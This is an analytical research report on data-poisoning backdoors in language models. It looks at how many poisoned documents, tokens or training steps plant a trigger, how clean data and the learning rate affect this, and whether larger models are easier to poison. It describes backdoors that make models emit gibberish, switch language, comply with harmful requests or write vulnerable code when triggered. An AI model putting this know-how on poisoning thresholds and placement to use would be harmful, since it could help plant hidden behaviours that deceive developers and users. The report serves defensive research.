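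How quickly a backdoor fades also depends on how the poisoned data was mixed in. Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor using three mixtures, which varied in how many sequences in a batch were poisoned and how often such batches occurred. All three reached an ASR of almost 100%, but they declined differently over at least 1,700 further batches of clean data. One fell faster than another at first but had a higher ASR after 3,000 batches. A high ASR immediately after poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last. With only three cases, they draw no conclusion about which mixtures last longest.

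The fine-tuning runs show the difference between dilution and forgetting most clearly. When the team put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. (A figure caption equates this with 32,000 training steps, but it would be about 3,100 at the stated batch size of 32.) When the team spread the poison through a dataset of 100,000 examples, the clean data made hardly any difference. According to the fitted equation, 34 poisoned examples would be enough for an 80% success rate in that case. On average, they would be about 2,900 examples apart, or roughly 90 steps (own arithmetic). The model evidently retains enough of the backdoor over 90 steps for the next poisoned example to build on, but not over 3,100.

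The other results on ordering are harder to interpret because the paper's text and captions seem to contradict each other. According to the text, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, while the captions describe poison at the beginning as mostly ineffective. Both could be true if 20 early examples leave a weak backdoor and 20 late ones leave none. The text and captions are consistent that poison at the end works well once there are about 100 examples, at least with a constant learning rate.

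Oddly, the 20 late examples failed even though no clean data followed them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the earlier clean fine-tuning makes the backdoor harder to learn, because an attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 than in one of 10,000. They have no good explanation for this, and it conflicts with their results on the Pythia checkpoints, where earlier clean training made no difference.

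The position of ordinary text in pretraining also affects how much of it a model memorises. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion parameters. When they inserted the text only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised it. When they inserted it only during the last quarter, the model memorised more than when it was spread throughout. However, *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) cites work from 2023 that found little effect of training order on memorisation.

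A fall in the success rate may not be permanent either. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that some email addresses a model had memorised and then forgotten could be extracted again after it trained on text that partly overlapped with them. It is unknown whether a weakened backdoor can return in the same way.

### Forgetting between one poisoned document and the next

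With 250 poisoned documents spread evenly through a Chinchilla-optimal corpus, the average gap between them is 48 million tokens for the 600M model and about 1 billion for the 13B model (own arithmetic). The 13B model trains on almost 22 times as much clean text between poisoned documents, yet its threshold count is at most two and a half times as high. Either models forget very little of a backdoor over a billion tokens, or larger models forget more slowly, which offsets the longer gaps.

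A backdoor forgotten at the rate Chang and colleagues measured for facts would weaken noticeably with further clean training. After they stopped inserting a fact into the training data of OLMo-7B, the model lost about a quarter of the resulting gain in the fact's probability with each tenfold increase in further training. If that trend continued, the gain would be gone after about 100 billion tokens.

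If the effect of a poisoned document faded on the same schedule as those facts, the first document would still have almost a quarter of its effect at the end of the 600M run. At the end of the 13B run, every document from the first 60% of training would have lost all of its effect. The total remaining effect of all 250 documents would be about eight times smaller for the 13B model (own arithmetic). A difference that large should have made the attack fail, so backdoors probably fade more slowly than those facts, or else the documents' effects don't simply add up.

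This is a rough calculation. Chang and colleagues tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens, so most of the decline to zero is extrapolated. The result also depends on the training setup. With batches one-sixteenth the size, forgetting was extrapolated to be complete after only about 3 billion tokens.

The most direct evidence for dilution comes from the main experiment of Wei and colleagues, who trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with up to 256 copies of each inserted text. For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on the larger corpus in nearly all their tests. Copies of a text inserted 256 times were on average about 390 million tokens apart in the smaller corpus and 2 billion apart in the larger (own arithmetic), gaps of the same order as those in the 13B backdoor run.

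They conclude that the frequency of a text relative to the size of the corpus determines memorisation. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because memorisation would be weaker on five times as much data if the extra data diluted the text's effect even slightly. To show that only relative frequency matters, they would need to find equal memorisation when the number of copies also rises fivefold.

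Even so, it seriously challenges the idea that clean data has no effect. The results may differ partly because Wei and colleagues used graded measures, such as the probability that a model gives to a passage, which can detect a small loss of memory. A backdoor can weaken and still pass a fixed test of success, especially when training continues well beyond the threshold count. The content also differs, since reproducing a passage or a person's details requires many exact tokens, while producing gibberish after a trigger requires no particular tokens.

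Research on memorisation also suggests why some learned material withstands more clean data than other material. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model, forgetting depends on the number of later training steps and on how similarly the model's neurons respond to the later examples. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf et al., 2026) found a related pattern in Pythia models. Updates from other training data tended to undo the memory of memorised sequences that occurred more than five times in the corpus, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep it. For memorised sequences that occurred five times or fewer, the other updates were on average almost unrelated to the memory and left it intact.

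The same lack of interference could help a model retain a trigger that never occurs in clean text. This is only an analogy, because Eichin and colleagues studied verbatim text rather than backdoors, and a trigger that appears in 250 documents is hardly rare by their definition. They also found that larger models forget less, which would help the 13B model retain the backdoor over its longer gaps between poisoned documents.

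None of these results shows how far apart poisoned documents can be before the attack fails. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be about 60 billion tokens apart on average (own arithmetic), nearly 60 times the longest average gap at which the attack succeeded in the pretraining runs.

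## Which unit to count poison in: documents, tokens or training steps

The finding that 250 documents were enough at every model size depends on what counts as a document. Souly and colleagues used documents of the same average length for every model and scattered them at random, so in their main runs the number of poisoned documents rose and fell with the number of poisoned tokens and the number of training updates that included any poison. We can't tell from these runs which of the three the backdoor depends on. That matters when comparing studies or applying the result to a model with different training settings.

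### Documents of different lengths

The documents in the gibberish runs averaged 1,680 tokens, about eight times as many as those of Hu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues equate 2,500 documents with 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token corpus, which is 500,000 tokens, or about 200 per document (own arithmetic). Those 2,500 documents are ten times the 250 that planted a gibberish backdoor, but they contain only about a fifth more tokens.

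Hu and colleagues also trained five models with just 250 poisoned documents each, in runs reported in an appendix. After post-training, none of these models produced the harmful command on any triggered prompt. The 250 documents contained only about 50,000 tokens, less than a third of the 168,000 tokens in the 100 documents that failed to plant a gibberish backdoor (own arithmetic). Too few tokens may therefore explain the failure, but the command is also a harder payload than gibberish, so the length of the documents may have had nothing to do with it.

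Tokens aren't a standard unit either, because different tokenizers divide the same text differently. Souly and colleagues' description implies that their poisoned documents average under 800 tokens in the tokenizer they used to generate the gibberish (own arithmetic). They report an average more than twice that, presumably because the models' tokenizer splits such strange text into more tokens.

Only some of the tokens in a poisoned document teach the backdoor. In the language-switching experiments on Pythia-6.9B, each poisoned sequence had 2,048 tokens, but only about a seventh of them were German text. Lengthening a document can add many tokens without adding another example of the trigger followed by the payload. Separating the effect of document count from that of token count would require training models on the same number of poisoned documents at several lengths, which neither team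 did.

### Poison concentrated in fewer updates

A model's parameters change once per batch, and each change is called a gradient step. Souly and colleagues tested whether it matters how the poison is divided among these steps. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B from its halfway checkpoint for 100 steps, using the language-switching backdoor. They poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in each poisoned batch, and included such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The table shows the share of all sequences that each combination poisons (own arithmetic).

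| Poison within a poisoned batch | Every step | Every second step | Every fifth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

These rates are thousands of times higher than those in the main pretraining runs.

For a given density of poison within a batch, the attack success rate (ASR) depended on how many poisoned sequences the model had trained on. Leaving four clean batches between poisoned ones made no difference. But when a larger share of each poisoned batch was poison, the model needed more poisoned sequences to learn the backdoor. For example, an overall rate of 10% can come from poisoning a tenth of every batch or half of every fifth batch. After 100 steps, models trained in these two ways have seen the same amount of poison and clean text. The first model has had poison in all 100 steps and the second in 20, so by the reported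 pattern the first needs fewer poisoned sequences.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. This is plausible because the model processes every sequence in a batch with the same parameter values, so it can't build on one poisoned sequence while processing another in that batch. Hundreds of similar sequences will also mostly push the parameters in the same direction. But they offer this only as a hypothesis for further work. They noticed the pattern in an experiment on data mixtures and did not run another to test the explanation.

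Their results don't quite fit a strict version of the hypothesis, in which only the number of poisoned steps matters, because the extra poisoned sequences in denser batches slightly reduced the number of steps needed. But if only the number of poisoned sequences mattered, raising the density from 10% to 50% would have cut the number of steps to a fifth. At these densities, then, the number of steps predicts success better than the number of sequences does.

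Confusion about units also affects the equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Pythia results,

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β).

The paper defines β as the number of poisoned samples, but β almost certainly counts batches of 1,024 sequences. The equation gives an attack success rate of 90% at β = 4 (own arithmetic). This can't be four sequences, but it matches the four fully poisoned batches that were enough in the checkpoint experiment. Reading the definition literally would underestimate the amount of poison by a factor of about a thousand.

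Research on rare tasks provides some independent evidence that concentrating examples in fewer steps makes them less effective. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, pretrained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters and inserted examples of an artificial task, comparing two tokens according to a hidden ordering. In one experiment, they kept the total number of examples fixed but varied the spacing, from one example in every batch to 100 examples every 100 batches. Models learned the task less well when the gaps were long, but short gaps made almost no difference.

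This fits the gradient-step hypothesis, but they attribute it to forgetting, in which other training data overwrites what the model learned from one group of examples before the next group arrives. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, since inserting examples a hundredth as often also makes the gaps a hundred times longer. Forgetting is a less likely explanation for the Pythia result, where at most four clean batches separated poisoned ones and the length of the gap made no difference.

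Poisoned documents scattered through a pretraining corpus would rarely share a batch. If the 600M model had trained on its 12 billion tokens in batches of about 2 million tokens, the same size as Pythia's, 250 documents would have been spread across about 245 batches. For the 13B model, nearly every document would have had its own batch (own arithmetic). Souly and colleagues therefore don't expect density within a batch to matter in realistic attacks. But if each poisoned document usually has its own batch, their threshold of 100 to 250 documents could equally be a threshold of 100 to 250 poisoned training steps.

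The next table compares the amount of poison in several experiments. The totals and most of the step counts were calculated for this report, and the step count for the gibberish runs is based on an assumed ordinary batch size.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Poisoned tokens | Steps with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 600M to 13B models (worked) | 250 | 420,000 | about 250 |
| Harmful command, 4B model (worked on 1.4% of prompts) | 2,500 | 500,000 | almost 2,500 |
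| Language switch, Pythia-6.9B, fully poisoned batches (worked) | about 4,100 | 8.4 million | 4 |
| Language switch, GPT-3.5-turbo fine-tuning (worked) | 50 to 90 | not reported | 50 to 90 |

Even for the same type of payload, switching to German, the number of examples differs by a factor of at least 45 between Pythia and GPT-3.5-turbo, and the number of steps by a factor of at least 12 in the opposite direction. The models and training methods also differ, so the table can't show which unit is right, but it does show that a count from one experiment doesn't carry over to another.

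### The learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, which affects how much a model learns from one poisoned example. Souly and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples with the language-switching backdoor. OpenAI's interface doesn't reveal the learning rate but lets users multiply it. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack success rate above 80% from 90 to 20.

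In these experiments, changing the learning rate affected the required poison count more than a hundredfold increase in clean data, which left the count between 50 and 90. A study that reports a threshold count without the learning rate therefore omits a factor that can change the count more than dataset size does.

The required number of poisoned examples didn't fall in proportion to the learning rate, though. Going from the lowest learning rate to the highest, a 16-fold increase, reduced it from 90 to 20. That is a factor of 4.5, close to the square root of 16 (own arithmetic). If success depended only on the product of learning rate and poisoned examples, about 6 examples would have been enough at the highest rate. The square root is a rough guide at best, because it describes only the two ends of one series of fine-tuning runs, and pretraining may behave differently.

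Lower learning rates also required more poison when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. The team can't tell whether the cause is the model's size, its learning rate or the fine-tuning method, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details. A similar problem can affect any comparison between models trained with different settings.

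The learning rate also changes during a single run. Hu and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.001 to 0.00001 during pretraining, so a document near the end moved the parameters far less than one seen when the rate was near its peak. In the Llama experiments, a falling learning rate made little difference when the poison was spread evenly through the data, but it made poison at the end of training much less effective. Random placement averages over the schedule, so the total count is a more stable measure than the effect of any one document.

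Privacy research supports the idea that the size of the update per example matters. *TRAP* (2026) compares ordinary training in batches with training in which each example gets its own update. On medical cases, one pass of individual updates led to as much memorisation as 70 passes in batches of 16 at the same learning rate. On essays, which were long and contained only a few sensitive tokens, a single individual update led to little memorisation, and several passes in batches led to more. So a large update for a document doesn't guarantee that the model learns a small part of it, which is another reason not to treat long and short poisoned documents as equal doses.

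### Batch size and the comparison between models

In the simplest form of gradient descent, where the loss is averaged over all the tokens in a batch, the contribution of one document to an update is proportional to

η · L / T.

Here η is the learning rate, L is the number of tokens in the document, and T is the number of tokens in the batch. Doubling the batch size halves the document's contribution, and so does halving the learning rate. Developers usually train larger models with larger batches and lower learning rates, so one poisoned document should contribute less to each update of a larger model.

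In practice, the reduction is probably smaller. Most developers use a version of the Adam optimiser, as Hu and colleagues did, which divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. A larger batch averages out more of the random variation between texts, so the typical gradient is smaller and the optimiser divides by less. When this variation makes up most of the gradient, one document's contribution is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. A batch four times larger would then halve the contribution instead of quartering it (own derivation).

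Even this weaker version of the argument has evidence against it. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion parameters in batches of 0.5 to 2 million tokens, keeping the total number of tokens and the share of book excerpts in each batch the same. The models trained with larger batches memorised more, especially of excerpts that occurred more than 32 times, whereas they should have memorised less if larger batches simply diluted each excerpt. The difference in overlap with the original text between the smallest and largest batches reached 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

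One explanation is that forgetting depends on the number of steps as well as the number of tokens. With batches four times larger, a model takes a quarter as many clean steps between two copies of the same excerpt. This would fit Chang and colleagues' finding that models forget facts after far fewer tokens when batches are small. A higher learning rate for the larger batches, a common adjustment, could also produce the result. In either case, larger batches might make each poisoned document's effect weaker at first but longer-lasting, and we can't tell from the formula for a single update which change is greater.

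The main experiments in *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) insert examples into batches of 32 sequences, and a check on a 160-million-parameter model inserts the same number per batch into batches of 1,024. The types of learning kept the same order of strength at both batch sizes, but the paper compares their absolute strength only within a single batch size. A threshold count is also an absolute value, so it may not carry over between batch sizes even if the general pattern does.

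Souly and colleagues do not report the batch size or learning rate for their models from 600M to 13B parameters, so their finding of a constant poison count can be read in two ways. If they followed the usual practice of using larger batches and lower learning rates for larger models, each poisoned document probably contributed less to each update of the 13B model, yet the attack worked just as well. The larger model may then have learned more from each exposure, an advantage that the constant count does not show. If they used the same settings for every model, the constant count applies to those settings, and a developer who followed the usual practice might raise the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a larger model.

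The effect could be substantial without showing up in their results. If the 13B model's learning rate were four times lower and the rough square-root relationship from GPT-3.5-turbo applied to pretraining, the model would need twice as many poisoned documents (own arithmetic). That increase could fit between the 100 documents that failed and the 250 that worked.

Hu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using the same peak learning rate and the same batch size, about 786,000 tokens, for all three of their model sizes. These settings therefore can't explain differences between their models. But a single learning rate may suit one size better than another, and developers usually change the learning rate as they scale up, so the comparison is somewhat less realistic.

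## Whether larger models are easier to poison

Several teams have concluded that larger models are "more susceptible" to poisoning, but the phrase can mean three things. An attacker might need fewer poisoned documents to backdoor a larger model. The larger model might produce the payload more often than a smaller model trained on the same amount of poison. Or its backdoor might last longer when training continues on clean data.

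A model can be more susceptible in one of these respects and not in another. Suppose a backdoor appears at about 150 poisoned documents in both a small and a large model, but the trigger then produces the payload 60% of the time in the small model and 95% in the large one. The large model is more susceptible at any dose above 150, but the attacker needs the same number of documents for both. Two models with quite different thresholds can also appear equally susceptible if both are trained on far more poisoned documents than the backdoor requires.

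Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs test how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs, but they narrow the threshold only to between 100 and 250. Nearly all the fine-tuning studies instead compare success across model sizes at the same dose of poison. There is little evidence on how model size affects whether backdoors persist. Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors planted through fine-tuning survived safety training better in larger models, but Souly and colleagues did not compare how fast models of different sizes forget the same backdoor.

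### Size and data in the pretraining runs

A little algebra shows why a Chinchilla-optimal series can't isolate the effect of size. Suppose the threshold count is proportional to

D^γ / N^a.

Here D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, γ measures how strongly clean data dilutes the poison, and a measures how much size helps the attacker. In a Chinchilla-optimal series, D is about 20 times N, so the threshold is proportional to N^(γ−a). If the threshold stays constant, γ and a must be equal, but they could both be zero or both be one half. In the runs by Souly and colleagues, the threshold changed by less than a factor of 2.5 while models and corpora grew 22-fold, so γ and a differ by less than 0.3 (own arithmetic).

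Training models of different sizes on the same data would directly measure the effect of model size. In these runs, the two models closest in amount of training data are the 600M model trained on 24 billion tokens (twice its Chinchilla-optimal amount) and the 2B model trained on 20 billion (half its Chinchilla-optimal amount). The 2B model is 3.3 times larger and was trained on a sixth less data. For both models, poisoning failed with 100 documents and worked with 250.

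These results rule out a very strong effect of model size. If the threshold fell in inverse proportion to the number of parameters, the 2B model would need at most 75 documents, so 100 would have been enough. A weaker effect is still possible. If the threshold fell in inverse proportion to the square root of size, it might be 220 documents for the 600M model and 120 for the 2B model, and every run would have had the same outcome (own arithmetic).

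The training curves narrow the range somewhat. In the runs with 500 documents, the curves for all combinations of model and corpus overlap. If the 2B model had needed only a little over half as many documents as the 600M model, its curve would have started to climb after about an eighth of training instead of a fifth or more. With 250 documents, the backdoor appeared sooner in the 2B model than in the 600M model, as expected if size helps the attacker, but it appeared later in the 7B and 13B models than in the 2B model. Souly and colleagues show the matched runs only in plots, with three seeds each, and don't say whether the two models had the same learning rate and batch size. The comparison is compatible with larger models being modestly easier to poison or no easier at all.

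Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens and found that their command backdoor succeeded more often at 4 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion. They measured this after post-training, so the backdoor may have succeeded more often partly because it persisted longer in the larger model.

### An indirect argument from constant success

Souly and colleagues think larger models are probably easier to poison. The larger models in their series trained on much more clean data, yet the same number of poisoned documents still worked. If the additional clean data weakens the attack at least slightly, something about larger models must make up for it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on this condition.

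Their evidence for that condition is weak. Doubling or halving the data at a fixed model size made no visible difference, and the equation they fitted to the Pythia results doesn't include dataset size. The fitted γ for their Llama fine-tuning results was about 0.02, which would raise the threshold by only 6% over a 22-fold increase in data (own arithmetic). There would then be little for model size to explain, because it would only have to offset that 6%.

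Even if backdoors do dilute, that wouldn't prove that larger models are easier to poison, because the threshold is only roughly constant. If γ were just under 0.3 and size had no effect, the threshold would grow from a little over 100 documents for the 600M model to 250 for the 13B model, and the same attacks would have succeeded and failed (own arithmetic). The training curves are evidence against this, since the backdoor didn't appear later in the 13B model than in the 600M model. The argument therefore has some force, but only for readers who already believe that backdoors dilute (γ above zero), for example because Wei and colleagues found that a larger corpus reduced the memorisation of inserted text.

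Souly and colleagues also conclude that attacks become easier as models scale up, but mainly for a different reason. A larger training corpus gives an attacker more places to plant text, while the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same. This would make attacks easier even if a 13B model learned as much from each poisoned document as a 600M model.

### Fine-tuning studies from 2023 and 2024

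Fine-tuning experiments can hold the data fixed while the model grows, so they separate the two factors much better. In an early example, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned versions of T5, an older Google model, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on tasks written as instructions. The training data included 100 poisoned examples, which taught the models to classify any text that mentioned a certain name as positive. The researchers then tested the models on negative texts from tasks that weren't in the training data.

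The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified these texts more than twice as often as the smallest one. Its error rate was close to 100%, so the 11-billion-parameter model's could hardly be higher. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate. When every poisoned example had a correct label, which makes such examples harder to spot, the error rate was 24.8% for the smallest model and 55.6% for a larger one.

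However, Wan and colleagues found the larger model less vulnerable to another attack, which was meant to make the model fail at any task when the name appeared. Scores fell by an average of 36.9 points for the 770-million-parameter model and 25.0 points for the 11-billion-parameter one. The poisoned models often produced one or two characters of nonsense, so this attack is more like the gibberish backdoor from the pretraining runs than the sentiment attack is. The difference between the sizes may partly be noise, because in one setting, where the poison was spread over 18 tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across repeated runs.

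Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, considered those results too mixed and too few to settle the question. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight series: two generations of Gemma, three of Llama, two of Qwen and one of Yi. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (0 to 100 examples) were harmful. The study therefore compares success across model sizes for the same number of poisoned examples.

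They tested three kinds of poison. One trained models to answer harmful requests, and another used hostile commentary on Joe Biden to make them politically biased. Neither of these used a backdoor trigger. The third was a backdoor that made a model write secure code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave the next.

Bowen and colleagues measured what each model learned as the change in its score after fine-tuning. They regressed this change on the logarithm of the number of parameters, with separate baselines for each series and poisoning rate, so the estimate reflects size differences within a series. The table converts their coefficients into the gain from a tenfold increase in size (this report's calculation, assuming natural logarithms). An epoch is one pass through the training set. The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if size made no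 difference.

| Poison | Range of score | Gain per tenfold size, 1 epoch | Gain per tenfold size, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0 to 1 | 0.09 (p = 0.03) | 0.15 (p = 0.001) |
| Political bias | −1 to 1 | 0.05 (p = 0.40) | 0.09 (p = 0.02) |
| Code backdoor | −1 to 1 | 0.04 (p = 0.18) | 0.06 (p = 0.13) |

Larger models learned more from all three kinds of poison, but the trend was weakest for the code backdoor, the only backdoor of the three. A gain of 0.06 on a two-unit scale is small, and Bowen and colleagues call the backdoor result inconclusive but suggestive. They also fine-tuned several OpenAI models, of which only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor, to a moderate degree and at the highest dose. GPT-4o mini is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, though OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes.

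Gemma 2 was a clear exception among the open models. Its larger versions learned less from the harmful answers and the biased commentary than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues singled out this series after seeing the results, so they corrected for the chance that the most extreme of eight series would look unusual by luck. They still put the probability of a reversed trend above 95% for both kinds of poison after five epochs, but the probability for the code backdoor was only 64%. They suggest distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, as a possible cause. They also note that the 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the trend may be reversed because the small model is unusual, not the larger ones.

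Without Gemma 2, the trend is statistically significant for all three datasets after every epoch, except that the backdoor result is marginal after the first. This result is useful if other developers are unlikely to reproduce whatever happened with Gemma 2. But excluding a series after seeing that it doesn't fit the trend will always make the trend look more consistent, so the estimates from all eight series are safer to rely on.

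### Capable models can score higher for other reasons

Part of the trend may come from the scoring. Bowen and colleagues wanted to measure whether a model was both willing and able to cause harm, so their scores depend on the quality of an answer as well as on its content. For the code backdoor, the formula before rescaling is

score = (1 − refusal) × (vulnerable − 0.5) × (quality − 3),

where refusal and vulnerable are each 0 or 1, and quality runs from 1 to 5.

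Two models that learn the backdoor equally well can get different scores if one writes better code. For example, both might write secure code before fine-tuning and always write vulnerable code afterwards when the trigger appears. If one writes code of quality 5, its score on triggered prompts rises from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. If the other writes code of quality 4, its score rises from −0.5 to 0.5, a gain of 1 (own arithmetic). The more capable model appears to have learned twice as much, and subtracting the score from before fine-tuning widens the gap between the models from 0.5 to 1. As printed, the formula also gives bad vulnerable code a negative score, just like good secure code.

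The scores for harmful answers have a similar problem, because more specific and convincing answers score higher. Before fine-tuning, most safety-trained models refuse harmful requests and score near zero, whatever their size. Once fine-tuning has removed the refusals, a larger model may score higher simply because it knows more.

This means that the size trend combines how readily models learn the harmful behaviour with how well they perform it. It doesn't show that the trend is an artefact. Bowen and colleagues could largely separate learning from performance for the backdoor by reporting how often each model wrote vulnerable code, which they already checked for in every answer.

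Souly and colleagues raised the same concern about harmfulness scores, which was one reason they chose language switching for their Pythia experiments. Whether a model has switched to German hardly depends on how capable it is. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to the sentiment attack by Wan and colleagues, because they counted only whether the model gave the wrong label. Their result is therefore still some evidence that larger models learn more from the same poison.

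### Large differences between model series

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models at another stage of post-training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. In one attack, they poisoned 3% of the data so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen brand, politician or political topic. Each model trained on the same dataset, so this too compares success at the same dose. The table gives the percentage-point increase in how often models mentioned the target, averaged over four targets.

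| Series | Increase in mentions, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B: 8; 1.5B: 29; 3B: 16; 7B: 31; 14B: 78; 32B: 54 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4B: 37; 14B: 82 |
| OLMo | 1B: 10; 7B: 15 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 11; 9B: 9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6B: 2; 9B: 1 |
| Llama 2 | 7B: 67; 13B: 12 |

The larger models were generally much easier to poison in the two Qwen series, but the larger Llama 2 model was much harder to poison than the smaller one. The attack barely worked on either Yi model, so the difference between them means little. The decline in Gemma 2 is also very small, although it is in the same direction as the one Bowen and colleagues found. At about the same size, the results range from 2 points for Yi 1.5 6B to 67 for Llama 2 7B, so the choice of series can matter more than a large change in size.

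The averages also combine very different results for the four targets. For one target, the result fell from 80 points in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to 19 in the 32-billion-parameter one, while for another it fell only from 84 to 77. Fu and colleagues conclude that greater size doesn't reliably make models more resistant. The table supports this conclusion, but not the stronger claim that greater size makes models more vulnerable.

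Research since then has added little that isolates model size. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on data that included text designed to teach a secret response that never appears in the data. They tentatively report that larger models seem more sensitive. But they trained the largest model on 10 billion tokens and the other two on 5 billion, so at the same poisoning rate it received twice as much poison. The comparison can't establish an effect of size because the larger dose could produce the same result.

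*Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) offers some evidence about thresholds but none of its own about model size, because it tested only one model. Vir and Bhatnagar fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on number sequences generated by a model that flattered its users, and GPT-2 became much more flattering at around 250 examples. The resemblance to the 250 documents of the pretraining runs is probably a coincidence, because they also happened to test 100 and then 250. The flattery had no trigger. They state that larger models are more susceptible, but they cite Bowen and colleagues for this.

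### Whether larger models learn more from each example

The usual explanation for a size effect is sample efficiency. Kaplan et al. reported in 2020 that larger language models need less data to reach a given level of performance, a result that Wan et al., Bowen et al. and Souly et al. all cite. If a larger model also learns more from each poisoned example, it should acquire a backdoor from fewer of them.

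That last step doesn't necessarily follow. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, a larger model reaches any given loss with fewer tokens because the term A/N^α is smaller. But the benefit of additional data depends only on the term B/D^β, which is the same for every model size (own derivation). A larger model can therefore have a lower loss at every point in training without gaining more from the next billion tokens. The formula also describes the average loss over all text, whereas a backdoor is a single rule that applies to almost none of it, so a model might learn that rule faster or slower than it learns everything else.

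Other explanations predict different results. Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at transferring what they learn from one task to another. This would matter in their sentiment experiment, which tested models on tasks that had no poisoned examples, but much less for a backdoor used in the same way it was trained. Bowen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models. They propose comparing harmful and harmless behaviours. If larger models learn both faster, sample efficiency is the likelier cause, but a stronger trend for harmful behaviour would suggest that safety training is involved.

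Larger models' greater capacity is a less likely cause, because a backdoor takes up very little capacity, unlike the hundreds of thousands of invented biographies that Gu and colleagues used.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The fine-tuning results suggest that larger models often learn more from the same poisoned data, but several differences between fine-tuning and pretraining limit how far this finding carries over. Most obviously, every model that Bowen and colleagues poisoned had already finished pretraining and safety training. An attacker who poisons pretraining targets a model that is still learning language and has no refusals to unlearn.

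Bowen and colleagues also trained on their data five times and Wan and colleagues ten times, whereas a poisoned document in pretraining may appear only once. The results after one pass are therefore the closest to pretraining, but they are the weakest, and only the trend for harmful answers was statistically significant.

The share of the data that was poisoned also differed greatly. The lowest poisoning rate Bowen and colleagues used, 0.5%, is about 140 times the rate in the 600M model with 250 documents and about 3,000 times the rate in the 13B model (own arithmetic). They checked whether the greater susceptibility of larger models shrinks at lower rates. After one epoch it did, for both harmful answers and political bias. After five epochs, it no longer depended on the rate for harmful answers and grew at lower rates for political bias. For the backdoor, it never clearly depended on the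 rate. They found no general pattern and warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a narrow range of rates.

The training settings also leave some doubt. Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate for all 24 models, although the learning rate can change how much poison an attack needs, and the best rate may vary with model size. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory. They think training all the parameters would give similar results but didn't test this.

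Most importantly, the fine-tuning studies keep the amount of clean data fixed, whereas a developer who follows the Chinchilla ratio trains larger models on more clean data. Any greater susceptibility of larger models in fine-tuning would therefore reduce the number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining only if it outweighed any dilution from the extra data.

In the pretraining curves, the 600M model lagged behind the larger ones with 250 poisoned documents but not with 500. This resembles the sentiment experiment of Wan and colleagues, where the smallest model lagged at a limited dose while the larger ones were close to the maximum. Greater size might therefore help an attacker mainly when the model is small and the dose is near the threshold. With three seeds per setting, this is only a plausible reading of the curves. Testing it would require doses between 100 and 250 documents in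 models of several sizes trained on the same data.

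## Why a fixed number of documents could be enough

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each poisoned document, and that this makes up for the extra clean data in their training. A simpler explanation is that if the trigger never occurs in clean text, then clean text contains no examples of what follows it, and adding more may have almost no effect on the backdoor. This explanation doesn't require larger models to learn more from each document. The derivation below is this report's own, but theorists have proved similar results for much simpler models.

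### A separate target for each context

The text before a token is its context. Let p(x) be the share of positions in the corpus with context x, p(y|x) the share of those positions where the next token is y, and q(y|x) the probability that the model gives to y. The average loss is then

L = Σₓ p(x) · Σᵧ p(y|x) · [−log q(y|x)].

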